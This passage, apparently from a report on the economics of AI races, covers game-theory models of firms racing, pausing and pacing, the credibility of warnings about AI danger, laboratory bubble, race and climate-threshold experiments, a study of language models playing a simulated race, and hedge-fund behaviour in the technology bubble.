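(*h* − *u* + *v*) / (ρ*u*)

The paper illustrates this with *u* at 0.5, *v* at 0.25, *h* at 1 and ρ at 0.1. If these are yearly rates, the limit is 15 years. It is so long because racing is nearly worthless when the chance of disaster is 63 percent a year. A firm can expect only 1.2 years' worth of its current profit if both firms race forever, compared with 10 years' worth if both stop now. Owners who discounted at 50 percent a year would need an average lag of less than three years.

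Even when detection is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would rather stop second. With an average lag of one year, a firm that stops first can expect 4.7 years of profit, and a firm that waits for its rival to stop can expect 6.9. Each may hold out for a while in the hope that the other stops first, as in a *war of attrition*. Faster detection reduces the reward for holding out, because the firm still racing has less time to build a lead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the expected overshoot beyond the cap shrinks toward zero as the lag does.

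### Rivals who may never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would respond sensibly to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Such a rival need not be irrational, since it might think the danger is negligible or have a government that would not let it stop. In this model, *trust* is the probability that the rival is willing to stop under the right conditions.

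There are two ways for willing firms to stop. They can both do so on a date they expect each other to observe, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. With an average detection lag of two years and the same rates as before, the paper's formulas give three zones:

- Below about 9 percent trust, no willing firm ever stops, and disaster is certain in every equilibrium.
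- Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms can stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium because neither would stop first.
- Above 17 percent, stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise race forever. Two willing firms may still both hold out, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent trust, the probability that they never stop is at most 4.4 percent.

These thresholds look low because the example is so dangerous that a firm has little to lose by stopping. If the hazard rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, even firms willing to stop would race until disaster in every equilibrium whenever trust was below about 38 percent. High trust does not make the world safe either. If each firm has a 50 percent chance of being willing to stop, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one is unwilling and will keep going until disaster.

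More transparency can make matters worse. The table shows a firm's expected payoff, in years of current profit, if it believes there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The second and third columns assume that a willing rival stops now. The fourth assumes that it stops only after learning that the firm has stopped.

| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Keep racing until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
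|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When the lag is four years, a firm that waits for confirmation keeps racing, and prolongs the danger, long after its rival has stopped. It does better to stop on the agreed date. When the lag is one year, waiting prolongs the danger much less, so each firm prefers to let the other stop first. Neither stops, because both are waiting and stopping first is still too risky. When the lag is six months, a willing rival responds quickly enough that stopping first is better than racing forever.

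In this example, cutting the average detection lag below about 2.3 years eliminates the early stop, and stopping becomes possible again only when the lag falls below about seven months. Between those points, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Just below seven months, the improvement is still fragile. Stopping second is better than stopping first, so two firms that are willing to stop may each wait for the other.

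Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper, including this odd effect, in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). He concluded that a slowdown would need information-sharing and verification tools, much like nuclear arms control. The model supports this if the tools are fast. But it also implies that when companies barely trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm unless something else increases their trust. Nobody has estimated real companies' trust, their detection lags or the hazard, so the width of the dangerous range for them is unknown.

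The model also depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a system stays dangerous after its makers stop improving it, a firm compares the gain from advancing with how fast the risk is growing. A high but constant risk then gives the firm no reason to stop, since it bears that risk either way. Raising the overall level of risk would even prolong the race, since the firms would have less to lose.

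### Races that can slow down and resume

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means letting AI capability grow only as fast as safety work and institutions advance. The heads of several other AI companies supported the idea. Within weeks, Fudenberg and Koh responded with a model in which two profit-maximizing firms can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time.

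Safety advances at a constant speed *z*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is no further along than safety. Once that firm is ahead of safety, the hazard is positive and may grow with the distance between them. A pause in this model removes the danger only once safety has caught up. Firms that are level with safety and advance at speed *z* are pacing, and they face no risk.

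Racing carries both firms ahead of safety, so the hazard may rise over time. To compare different patterns of risk, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety line worth the same. It has two cutoffs. As before, *u* is the proportional gain from a firm's own progress and *v* the loss from its rival's:

Lower cutoff = (1 − *z*)(*u* − *v*)

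Upper cutoff = (1 − *z*)*u*

If both firms race instead of pacing, each gets extra growth of *u* − *v* per unit of extra speed. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, this growth outweighs the risk, so both firms prefer a joint race. The game is then Deadlock, and the firms race.

The upper cutoff concerns a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader paces for a moment, it gives up growth of (1 − *z*)*u* but avoids the hazard for that moment. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, this is worthwhile even though the rival is catching up. Both firms racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms would prefer pacing.

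These results cover strategies in which a firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the state of safety. Firms can sometimes do even better than they would by pacing if they base their choices on the whole history of the race, for example by taking turns to develop.

In the paper's main example, *u* is 2, *v* is 1 and *z* is one half. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so the race could go either way. The discount rate is 3, which is reasonable if the unit of time is long. If one unit is 20 years, a firm racing at full speed gains 10 percent a year from its own progress and loses 5 percent a year from its rival's, its owners discount at 15 percent a year, and the effective hazard is 4.5 percent a year.

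Suppose one firm is level with safety and slightly ahead of its rival. It can race at once, or pace until the rival draws level. Its payoff, measured relative to its current profit, depends on what happens next:

| What the leader does | What both do after the rival draws level | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | the rival never draws level | 0.3448 |
| Paces until caught | race | 0.3396 |
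| Paces until caught | pace | 0.3699 |

Slowing down lowers the leader's value by about 1.5 percent if the rival keeps racing, but raises it by 7 percent if the rival would slow down too. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same once it has caught up. This test is much less demanding than those in the one-off games, because the leader can see whether the rival races and resume racing if it does.

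Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at nine-tenths of maximum speed in this example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, since firms would give up very little growth by keeping to safety's pace. Patience also helps when the hazard rises during a race, because patient owners give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. Strong rivalry helps too if *v* is almost as large as *u*, because most of what one firm gains from its progress then comes out of the other's profits, and the firms lose little by slowing down together.

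Whether firms pause also depends on how far the leading systems are ahead of safety when the race begins. If the gap is wide, pausing means a long wait without growth while the danger persists. Beyond a certain gap, firms do better to keep racing, even in a market where they would have paced if they had started earlier. A pause might therefore fail when safety work is far behind, even if the firms trust each other.

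### The threat behind pacing, and how a lag weakens it

Firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other departs from the agreed speed. If firms see each other's progress immediately, a firm that cheats gains almost no lead before its rival responds, so it is choosing between pacing together and racing together. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing forever if and only if each prefers the joint pace to the joint race at every stage.

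The threat is believable because, at these levels of hazard, a firm's best reply to a rival that is racing for good is to race too. The possibility of a ruinous race helps keep the firms at a safe pace. Above the upper cutoff, the threat would no longer be believable, but the firms wouldn't need it, because the danger alone would give each a reason to keep to that pace.

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn only after a delay that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh assume a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and that both profit and danger begin with deployment. A firm can race in secret for the whole lag before its rival notices. With *z* at one half, a lag of four years gives the firm a lead worth two years of work at full speed. The rival then races as well, but the first firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

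Pacing can survive a lag only up to the length at which secret racing becomes worth as much as pacing. The next table applies the formula to the paper's example, where one unit of time is 20 years and the hazard is constant whenever deployed systems are ahead of safety.

| Hazard rate when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 2.5% a year or less | none |
| 3% a year | 1.8 years |
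| 3.5% a year | 3.9 years |
| 4% a year | 7 years |
| 4.5% a year | 12 years |
| 5% a year or more | any lag |

In the original units, the limit for a hazard of 0.9 is about 0.61. If profits, discounting and risk all moved five times as fast, each lag in the table would be a fifth as long. AI companies' actual lags, usually months, would then matter only when the hazard was just above the lower cutoff, where firms gain so little from pacing that even a small head start would tempt them.

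A firm can therefore benefit from letting others, such as outside evaluators, see its unreleased models, because this reassures its rival and keeps the rival pacing. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, faster detection could do harm, because a firm watched for proof that its rival had stopped, and faster proof made waiting more attractive. Here the firm watches for cheating, which is less attractive when it is discovered sooner. However, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag up to the upper cutoff, so openness can protect an agreement to pace but may not be enough to start one.

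### What the two models leave out

Both models have only two firms, which face the same profit function and the same danger. The reasoning that caps the first race also holds for more than two firms if every firm sees every stop immediately, but Fudenberg and Koh don't extend their results on lags and trust in the same way. Real competitors also differ in how much they would lose by stopping and how far behind they are.

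In Gan's scenario with three labs, the period in which AI overtakes the best human experts lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much research they devote to capabilities. Gan also considers complete openness, in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. The labs then slow to the coordinated pace on their own, because none can get ahead and each bears all the hazard that its research adds. Publishing discoveries goes much further than letting rivals see how advanced a model is, since it gives them the means to build one. It also removes most of the reward for making discoveries, which companies that depend on investors' money would find hard to accept.

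Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. They note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain and would race in fewer cases. The models therefore show how much restraint self-interest alone could produce, and a company head who sincerely feared extinction should be willing to accept more.

A more doubtful assumption in the second model is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, even during a pause. Companies pay for much of the safety research, and a race may draw money and people away from it, which would make racing more dangerous than the model implies. But researchers often need the newest systems to study how such systems fail, so safety might advance more slowly during a pause, and firms would then have to wait longer for it to catch up.

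Finally, the firms in both models know how large the hazard is and agree about it. Real companies rely on their own tests, and much of what each knows about the danger comes from rivals who may gain by exaggerating it.

### Why a rival may not believe a warning

A lab gains if its rivals slow down while it carries on, so they have reason to discount both its warnings and its assurances that it would pause. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines the consequences of this distrust for two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

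A rival may discount a lab's warning if the lab could be warning opportunistically. In an example with invented numbers, a danger is real in one case out of five. An honest lab warns only when the danger is real, while an opportunistic lab always warns. A rival that thinks the two kinds of lab are equally common will put the chance of real danger at only one in three after hearing a warning. If the rival has its own test that catches 80 percent of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of other cases, a positive result raises that chance to 80 percent.

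Doubts about the warning also change what the honest lab does. Suppose the lab would lose 100 in a disaster and 2 by carrying out a safety project, including the ground it would lose in the race. If both labs carry out the project, the danger disappears, but one lab alone removes only a quarter of it. A lab that is sure its rival will join in should act when the chance of disaster reaches 2 percent. If it thinks the rival has a one-in-three chance of joining in, it should wait until the chance of disaster reaches 4 percent, and if it expects no help, 8 percent.

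The ICML paper calls its version of this problem a "hysteresis trap". Labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings then fail to make them act together. Publishing only the most alarming evidence makes this worse, because rivals who suspect a lab of selecting its results have less reason to trust any of them. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This is a problem in a race, because such a rival is probably nearly as advanced as the lab giving the warning.

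When Anthropic warned in November 2025 about a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that people were "being played" by those who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Fortune (2025) reported that he saw the warning as a way to get legislators to limit open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Meta had released such models, so it had an interest in the matter too.

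Amodei's call to pace the frontier met the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. A general slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage, so the leader has a reason to ask for one whether or not it fears disaster.

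Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the companies' concern was real. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to the companies, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He added that the heads of the companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote.

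This is good evidence that the general warnings are sincere, but it is less useful to a rival judging a particular warning. Outside researchers can confirm that many experts fear AI, but they usually can't confirm that a lab's unreleased model behaved dangerously, or that the danger is large enough to justify stopping now. A person who sincerely believes in a danger may also still prefer the remedy that suits his company.

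An offer is easier to believe when the leader gives up something to make it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up before both settle into the same pace. A leader that only wanted to protect its lead would prefer to freeze everyone's position, so the rival learns something from the leader's willingness to give up its lead that it couldn't learn from a warning. In their example, a failed slowdown causes only a small loss, which suggests that the leader needn't sacrifice much to send such a signal, though a signal that requires less sacrifice is also easier to fake.

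Tan doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster, would change much on its own. Some people hope it would, because everyone would see it and no company could be accused of inventing it. But in Tan's model the harm from catastrophe cancels out of the players' choice, so a higher estimate of that harm changes little. It can even speed up the race by raising the "saviour premium" of a player who thinks its own system is the safer one. He expects a warning shot to work only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm or taking part of the winner's profits.

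Fudenberg and Koh's first model gives the opposite result. If both firms learned that the hazard was higher at every level of technology, they would reach the point where *u* equals *h* sooner, and they would stop there if they could observe each other well. The results differ because Tan's player cannot prevent its rival from deploying a dangerous system, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firm can expect its rival to see it stop and do the same. A warning shot would therefore be most useful to companies that could already observe one another, and least useful to those that expected a rival to go ahead regardless.

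## Laboratory experiments on bubbles, races and shared disasters

The players in the models calculate their best move correctly and usually expect others to do the same. Real people may not, so researchers have paid volunteers to play simplified versions of these games.

### Bubbles with real money

*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) tested bubble riding on 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students played in groups of six, and each held a share whose price started at 1 unit. The price rose 2 percent every period, and a period lasted about half a second. The share's true value rose with the price at first, but in each period there was a 1 percent chance that it would stop growing. After it stopped, each student received a private message that the price was above the true value. These messages arrived at random times over the next 90 periods in one version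 and over the next 50 in another.

A round ended when three of the six had sold. Those three received the price at which they sold, and the others received only the true value. The students played 45 rounds in changing groups and earned about $15 each. In early trials they listened for mouse clicks to tell when others were selling, so Brunnermeier and Morgan had them sell by moving the pointer over a box. In a third version, the screen showed every sale as it happened.

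In theory, students should wait longer when the messages are more spread out. Once they see a sale, the others should all sell immediately, because everyone then knows that the price is too high and only two places remain. The table shows the predictions and the averages for the last 25 rounds, both measured in periods.

| | Messages over 90 periods, sales hidden | Messages over 50 periods, sales hidden | Messages over 90 periods, sales visible |
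|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted wait after the message | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller only) |
| Actual wait of the first seller | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Actual wait of the third seller | 12 | 7 | not comparable |
| Predicted gap between first and second sale | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Actual gap between first and second sale | 23 | 19 | 4 |

The students rode the bubble, and they rode it longer when news spread slowly, as the theory predicts. The actual waits in the table are too short because they leave out students who were still waiting when the round ended. Correcting for this, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimated average waits of 17 periods with slow news and 11 with fast news. The speed of news therefore affected the students much less than the theory implies.

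When sales were visible, the second student sold about two seconds after the first, compared with about twelve seconds when sales were hidden. AI companies would not necessarily follow a rival that stopped. A trader follows because she is about to lose money by staying, whereas a company may gain by carrying on.

Some students sold before a bubble had formed. In more than a tenth of the rounds in both 90-period versions, three students had sold before the price passed the true value. Students also sold sooner after the message if the price had been rising for a long time. Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that some of them took their profit once the price reached a level they were happy with. An investor who follows such a rule may sell before a crash without trying to predict when others will sell.

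*Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments* describes a replication with two other groups of participants. They too sold earlier than predicted, but moved closer to the prediction as they repeated the game. They waited less when they had to decide while the price was rising than when they chose a selling time in advance, which suggests that people plan to stay in a bubble longer than they can bear to. Practice matters for the comparison with AI because Brunnermeier and Morgan's results come from students who had already played 20 rounds, whereas a company goes through the AI race only once. The students also knew that the message was always true, and anyone who sold in time was safe.

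In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2012) studied an asset that everybody knew to be worthless, unlike the clock game, where each trader learns privately that the price is too high. They offered the asset to 234 business students at the University of Toulouse, in groups of three. The students traded in a line, and each saw only the price, not her place in the line. The price was always a power of ten and rose tenfold from one trader to the next. A student who bought risked 1 euro of her own, and the experimenters paid the rest of the price. She received 10 euros if the next student bought the asset from her and nothing otherwise. A student who declined kept her euro. Each student decided once, without seeing what the others did.

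In the version without a maximum price, a student who saw a price of 1 or 10 knew she was not last. At any higher price, she had a four in seven chance of being last. All the students who saw a price of 1 or 10 bought the asset, compared with 54 percent of those who saw a higher price.

Buying was a reasonable gamble even for the second group. If the next student had a 54 percent chance of buying, the chance of reselling was 3/7 × 0.54, or 23 percent, and the expected payment was 2.30 euros. Nearly half of the students still kept their euro. Moinas and Pouget also measured the students' risk aversion with a separate set of gambles, but it did not reliably predict who would buy.

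In other versions, the experimenters announced a maximum price. A student offered the asset at that price knows she is last, so by backward induction nobody should buy. Yet 77 percent of the students who saw a price of 1 or 10 and knew they were not last still bought. Three of the 29 students who knew they were last also bought, although they were certain to lose their euro.

Even so few mistakes can undermine backward induction. If one in ten of the last traders buys, the trader just before can expect 1 euro from buying (0.1 × 10), the same as from declining. She may therefore buy fairly often, which makes buying clearly profitable for the trader before her. Moinas and Pouget found that a model with random mistakes of this kind fitted the choices better than one in which people underestimate how carefully others reason. Students were also more likely to buy the further they were from the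 maximum price.

Public warnings, like those about AI, may therefore fail to stop people who expect some others to carry on. People still speculated when the game was repeated and when the players were executives studying for business degrees. But the experiment tests whether people enter a bubble, not when they leave it, and nobody could lose more than a euro. The experimenters covered the rest of the price, which put the students in a similar position to fund managers investing other people's money.

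### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, gave each player a rival to overtake, which neither bubble game does. In the study, 340 people completed an online race in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. The payments for individual rounds were worth less than 5 pence each.

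Each unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. For a player who always chose unsafe development, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback.

The players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices in the race. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers' main findings come from a later search for other patterns in the data, so they need confirmation from a new experiment.

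The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just done so. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high as after the rival had chosen safely, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. This may be partly because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for such differences, the effect on players who had just acted safely themselves fell from 1.9 times the odds to 1.3, and could have been due to chance.

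The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had acted safely, a player who was one step further behind had about a third higher odds of making an unsafe choice. But this effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first-round choice, and it disappeared if the player's own last move had been unsafe. Across all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless. This may be because reckless players tend to get ahead, which makes it hard to tell whether a player's position affects her choices or results from them.

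The rules also give players a financial reason to copy each other. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always act safely, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, she wins the whole prize with a 7 percent chance of a setback, and can expect 103 points. The other is left with about 9, unless he also makes an unsafe choice and restores the tie. Players could therefore copy a rival out of fear or distrust, but also because they have calculated that it protects their share of the prize. Real races may put less pressure on competitors, because a company slightly behind the leader can still sell its products.

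The setback also differs from the disaster that AI companies warn about, because it wipes out only the reckless player's payoff and never harms her rival. The experiment therefore shows how people weigh risk to themselves against speed, but not how they behave when a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same race against copies of themselves and compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human players.

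| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their average rates. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its games matched none of the patterns.

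Some models responded to the risk much more than people did. In a theoretical benchmark for this race, 99 percent of choices are unsafe at the lowest risk level, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. People's choices hardly changed between the middle and highest risk levels. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at the lowest level and almost never did at the highest. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, but other models' choices depended more on the level of risk or on who was ahead.

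The models were also very sensitive to their instructions. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as willing to take large risks instead of none, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. The results of a simulated race may therefore reflect the description given to the model more than how companies behave.

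Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither chose it steadily more often as the number of rivals grew, although several of the theoretical models predict that more rivals make competitors more reckless. But adding players also changed the payments for each round, so these races do not isolate the effect of more competition.

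It is unclear how well the models understood the game. A small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but Pham and colleagues tested only Qwen this way. Their game also kept the original's private setback, so it provides no evidence about shared disasters either.

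### Disasters that strike the whole group

Experiments on shared disasters come mostly from research on climate change. Each player receives some money and decides how much to spend on cutting imaginary emissions. If the group spends too little, it crosses a tipping point and everybody, including those who contributed, loses a large sum.

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used such a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) to compare different kinds of uncertainty. When players knew where the tipping point was, they almost always avoided it. They also avoided it when they knew its position but were unsure how much they would lose by crossing it. When they did not know its position, cooperation collapsed.

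An example with invented numbers shows why the position matters so much. Suppose ten players must contribute 100 euros between them, and each will lose 15 euros if they fall short. If the other nine contribute 10 euros each, the tenth should do the same, because contributing 10 euros saves her 15. If the others contribute nothing, she cannot reach the target alone and should keep her money. These incentives make the game a stag hunt. If the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 20 euros, the average is still 15, and a player who goes by the average should make the same choice.

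If the target is instead equally likely to be any amount between 50 and 150 euros, one more euro lowers the chance of disaster by at most 1 percentage point. This saves the player who pays it 15 cents on average, so she should keep the euro whatever the others do. But it saves the group 1.50 euros, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if everyone contributed.

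In general, if the possible targets cover a range of *w* euros and each player would lose *L*, one more euro saves the player who pays it *L*/*w*. Contributing can be worthwhile only if:

*w* < *L*

In the example, the players could still cooperate if the target lay between 95 and 105 euros, but not if the range were wider than 15 euros. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a similar dividing line, where theory predicts that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is small and fails when it is large.

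*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* considers signs of an approaching tipping point as a possible remedy. In the example, a warning that narrowed the range from 100 euros to 50 would be a great scientific advance, but the range would have to fall below 15 before a warning made anyone contribute. Similarly, tests that narrow down the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous might have little effect on a race until they are quite precise.

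Other threshold experiments have given the same basic result. According to the review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups coordinate well when they know the threshold and almost always fail when they do not. But people still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold and the danger only grows gradually.

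Players are also less likely to keep their word when they don't know where the tipping point is. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players first proposed a target for the group and then pledged an amount of their own. When they knew the tipping point, their proposals, pledges and payments matched closely. When they did not, they pledged less than their proposals required and paid less than they had pledged. The uncertain tipping point creates the incentive to break a pledge in such a group, though a broken pledge may look like a failure of trust.

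In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) gave groups a target without telling them exactly when they had to reach it. This uncertainty made people more likely to respond in kind to others' contributions, but also made groups more polarized. Players in the AI race experiment similarly tended to answer safe choices with safe choices and unsafe ones with unsafe ones.

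AI companies don't know what level of capability would cause a catastrophe, which puts them closer to the groups that failed. But how much uncertainty it takes to stop players from contributing also depends on how much they could lose. In the example, players who stood to lose 150 euros instead of 15 would have reason to contribute even when the target could be anywhere between 50 and 150. A company that feared losing everything might hold back despite great uncertainty, especially if it gave up little by doing so. Experiments in which people can lose only modest sums cannot settle whether it would.

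The climate games also have no prize for getting ahead. A player who contributes gives up some money but does not lose customers to players who keep their money. An AI company that holds back may make less progress and lose its place in the market, so the games probably make restraint look easier than it would be in a race.

### Private and shared risk compared

The experiments differ most in how well a careful player can protect herself.

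| Experiment | Who suffers the loss | What protects a player |
|---|---|---|
| Clock game | those who have not sold in time | selling before the crash |
| Bubble game | a buyer who cannot resell | refusing to buy |
| AI race with people or language models | a winner, or tied player, who made unsafe choices | always acting safely |
| Threshold games | everyone in the group | enough contributions from the whole group |

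The timing explanation has the clearest experimental support, but only in a market that people can leave safely. In the clock game, students who knew that the price was too high still waited to sell, and they waited longer when it was harder to guess what the others knew. This makes it plausible that some investors knowingly ride an AI bubble. It is much weaker evidence about companies, because they would still be exposed to a disaster after they left the race.

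The threshold games suggest that lack of trust may not fully explain the race. Groups of strangers usually cooperated when cooperation was an equilibrium, even though each player could have feared that the others would not pay. They failed when uncertainty about the threshold made it profitable for each player to hold back money. If AI companies are in a similar position, learning more about one another's intentions would help less than learning more about where the danger begins, or changing what each gains by continuing. The comparison is imperfect because the players could all see the rules, whereas companies disagree about how great the danger is and may hide what they know about it.

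The AI race experiment suggests that one competitor's recklessness can spread to another, but it cannot show whether players race because they distrust their rival or because they want the prize. Researchers could test this by varying the size of the prize and letting players see the rival's choice before they make their own. Players who race only out of distrust should act safely once they see that the rival has done so, even if the prize is large.

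None of these experiments combines a prize for the leader with a disaster that strikes everybody. The AI race game could do so if a single random draw decided whether both players lost their earnings. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and one player always chooses unsafe development. In the original game, a rival who always acts safely can expect about 5 points. Under the new rule she could expect only about 2, because her caution would no longer protect her. If she raced as well, she could expect 27 points in either version. A shared disaster would therefore make being the only careful player even less attractive, although both players would still get 59 points if they both stayed safe.

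## Market records: what informed investors did in past bubbles and do now

The students in the clock game played for small stakes. Stock filings, bank ledgers and property records show what professionals did with much larger sums, but the professionals' reasons are harder to establish than they would be in a laboratory.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examines how some of the best-informed investors behaved between 1998 and 2000, when American technology shares rose and crashed. It cites an estimate that, at the peak, internet share prices made sense only if the average company's earnings would grow faster than those of some of the fastest-growing companies in history, and if investors were willing to go decades without a return.

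Hedge funds can bet on falling prices, so they should have been among the first to bet against the bubble. American law requires any institution that manages more than $100 million to report its larger shareholdings every quarter. Brunnermeier and Nagel collected these reports for 53 hedge fund managers. They took the names from lists published before 1998, so that success during the bubble would not affect who was in the sample. They defined technology shares as shares in the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in price in about two years, then lost more than half of their gains by the end of 2000.

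| | Technology's share of hedge funds' stock holdings | Technology's share of the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 (peak) | 31% | 21% |

The funds had cut their technology holdings earlier in 1999, then bought heavily in a single quarter, just before the last and steepest part of the rise. Technology shares almost doubled again between the end of September and February.

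The reports leave out short positions, so a fund could have owned technology shares while betting against them elsewhere. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this by comparing the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares and of the whole market. Funds run by the five largest managers performed as though about half of their net investment in shares was in technology. Even funds that specialized in short selling didn't bet specifically against technology shares until after July 1999.

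The funds as a group did not leave at the peak, but individual shares peaked at different times, and the funds often sold a share before its price fell. One quarter before a technology share peaked, they owned 0.54 percent of the company on average. By the end of the peak quarter they owned 0.40 percent, and they kept selling afterward. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings at the end of each quarter would have beaten similar shares by 4.5 percent over the next quarter. Their other holdings had no clear advantage.

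This pattern suggests the managers knew prices were too high, since believers in the internet would have had less reason to sell. But the study covers only twelve quarters, too few to separate skill from luck with much confidence. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work a clinical study and not a formal test of any theory.

It is also unclear whether hedge funds could have ended the bubble by selling at the same time. They managed between $150 billion and $200 billion in total, while Nasdaq shares were worth more than $5 trillion. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, informed traders together have enough money to bring the price down, but hedge funds would probably have needed much larger investors to join them. The record is therefore good evidence that professionals rode the bubble, but weaker evidence that their failure to sell together kept it going.

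### How a fund can be ruined by being right too soon

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why a professional investor might not bet against a price she knows is wrong. Most professionals invest other people's money, and their clients understand the strategy too little to judge it by anything but its results. If the price moves further from the true value, the manager loses money just as her bet becomes more promising. Her clients can't tell whether she is unlucky or incompetent, so it may be rational for them to withdraw their money.

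In Shleifer and Vishny's example, the price of an underpriced asset, worth 1, falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The funds that own it lose 15 percent, and withdrawals bring the total fall in their assets to 18 percent. The funds then have to sell some of the asset when it is cheapest.

The same thing can happen in a bubble. Suppose a manager with $100 million knows that a share priced at $100 is worth $50. She borrows 500,000 shares and sells them, planning to buy them back more cheaply. Her broker requires that the borrowed shares never be worth more than her fund. The price rises to $150 before it falls to $50. At $150 she has lost $25 million, which leaves $75 million in the fund, and the final result depends on her clients:

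| Clients withdraw at $150 | Shares she can keep betting against | Final profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 500,000 | +$25 million |
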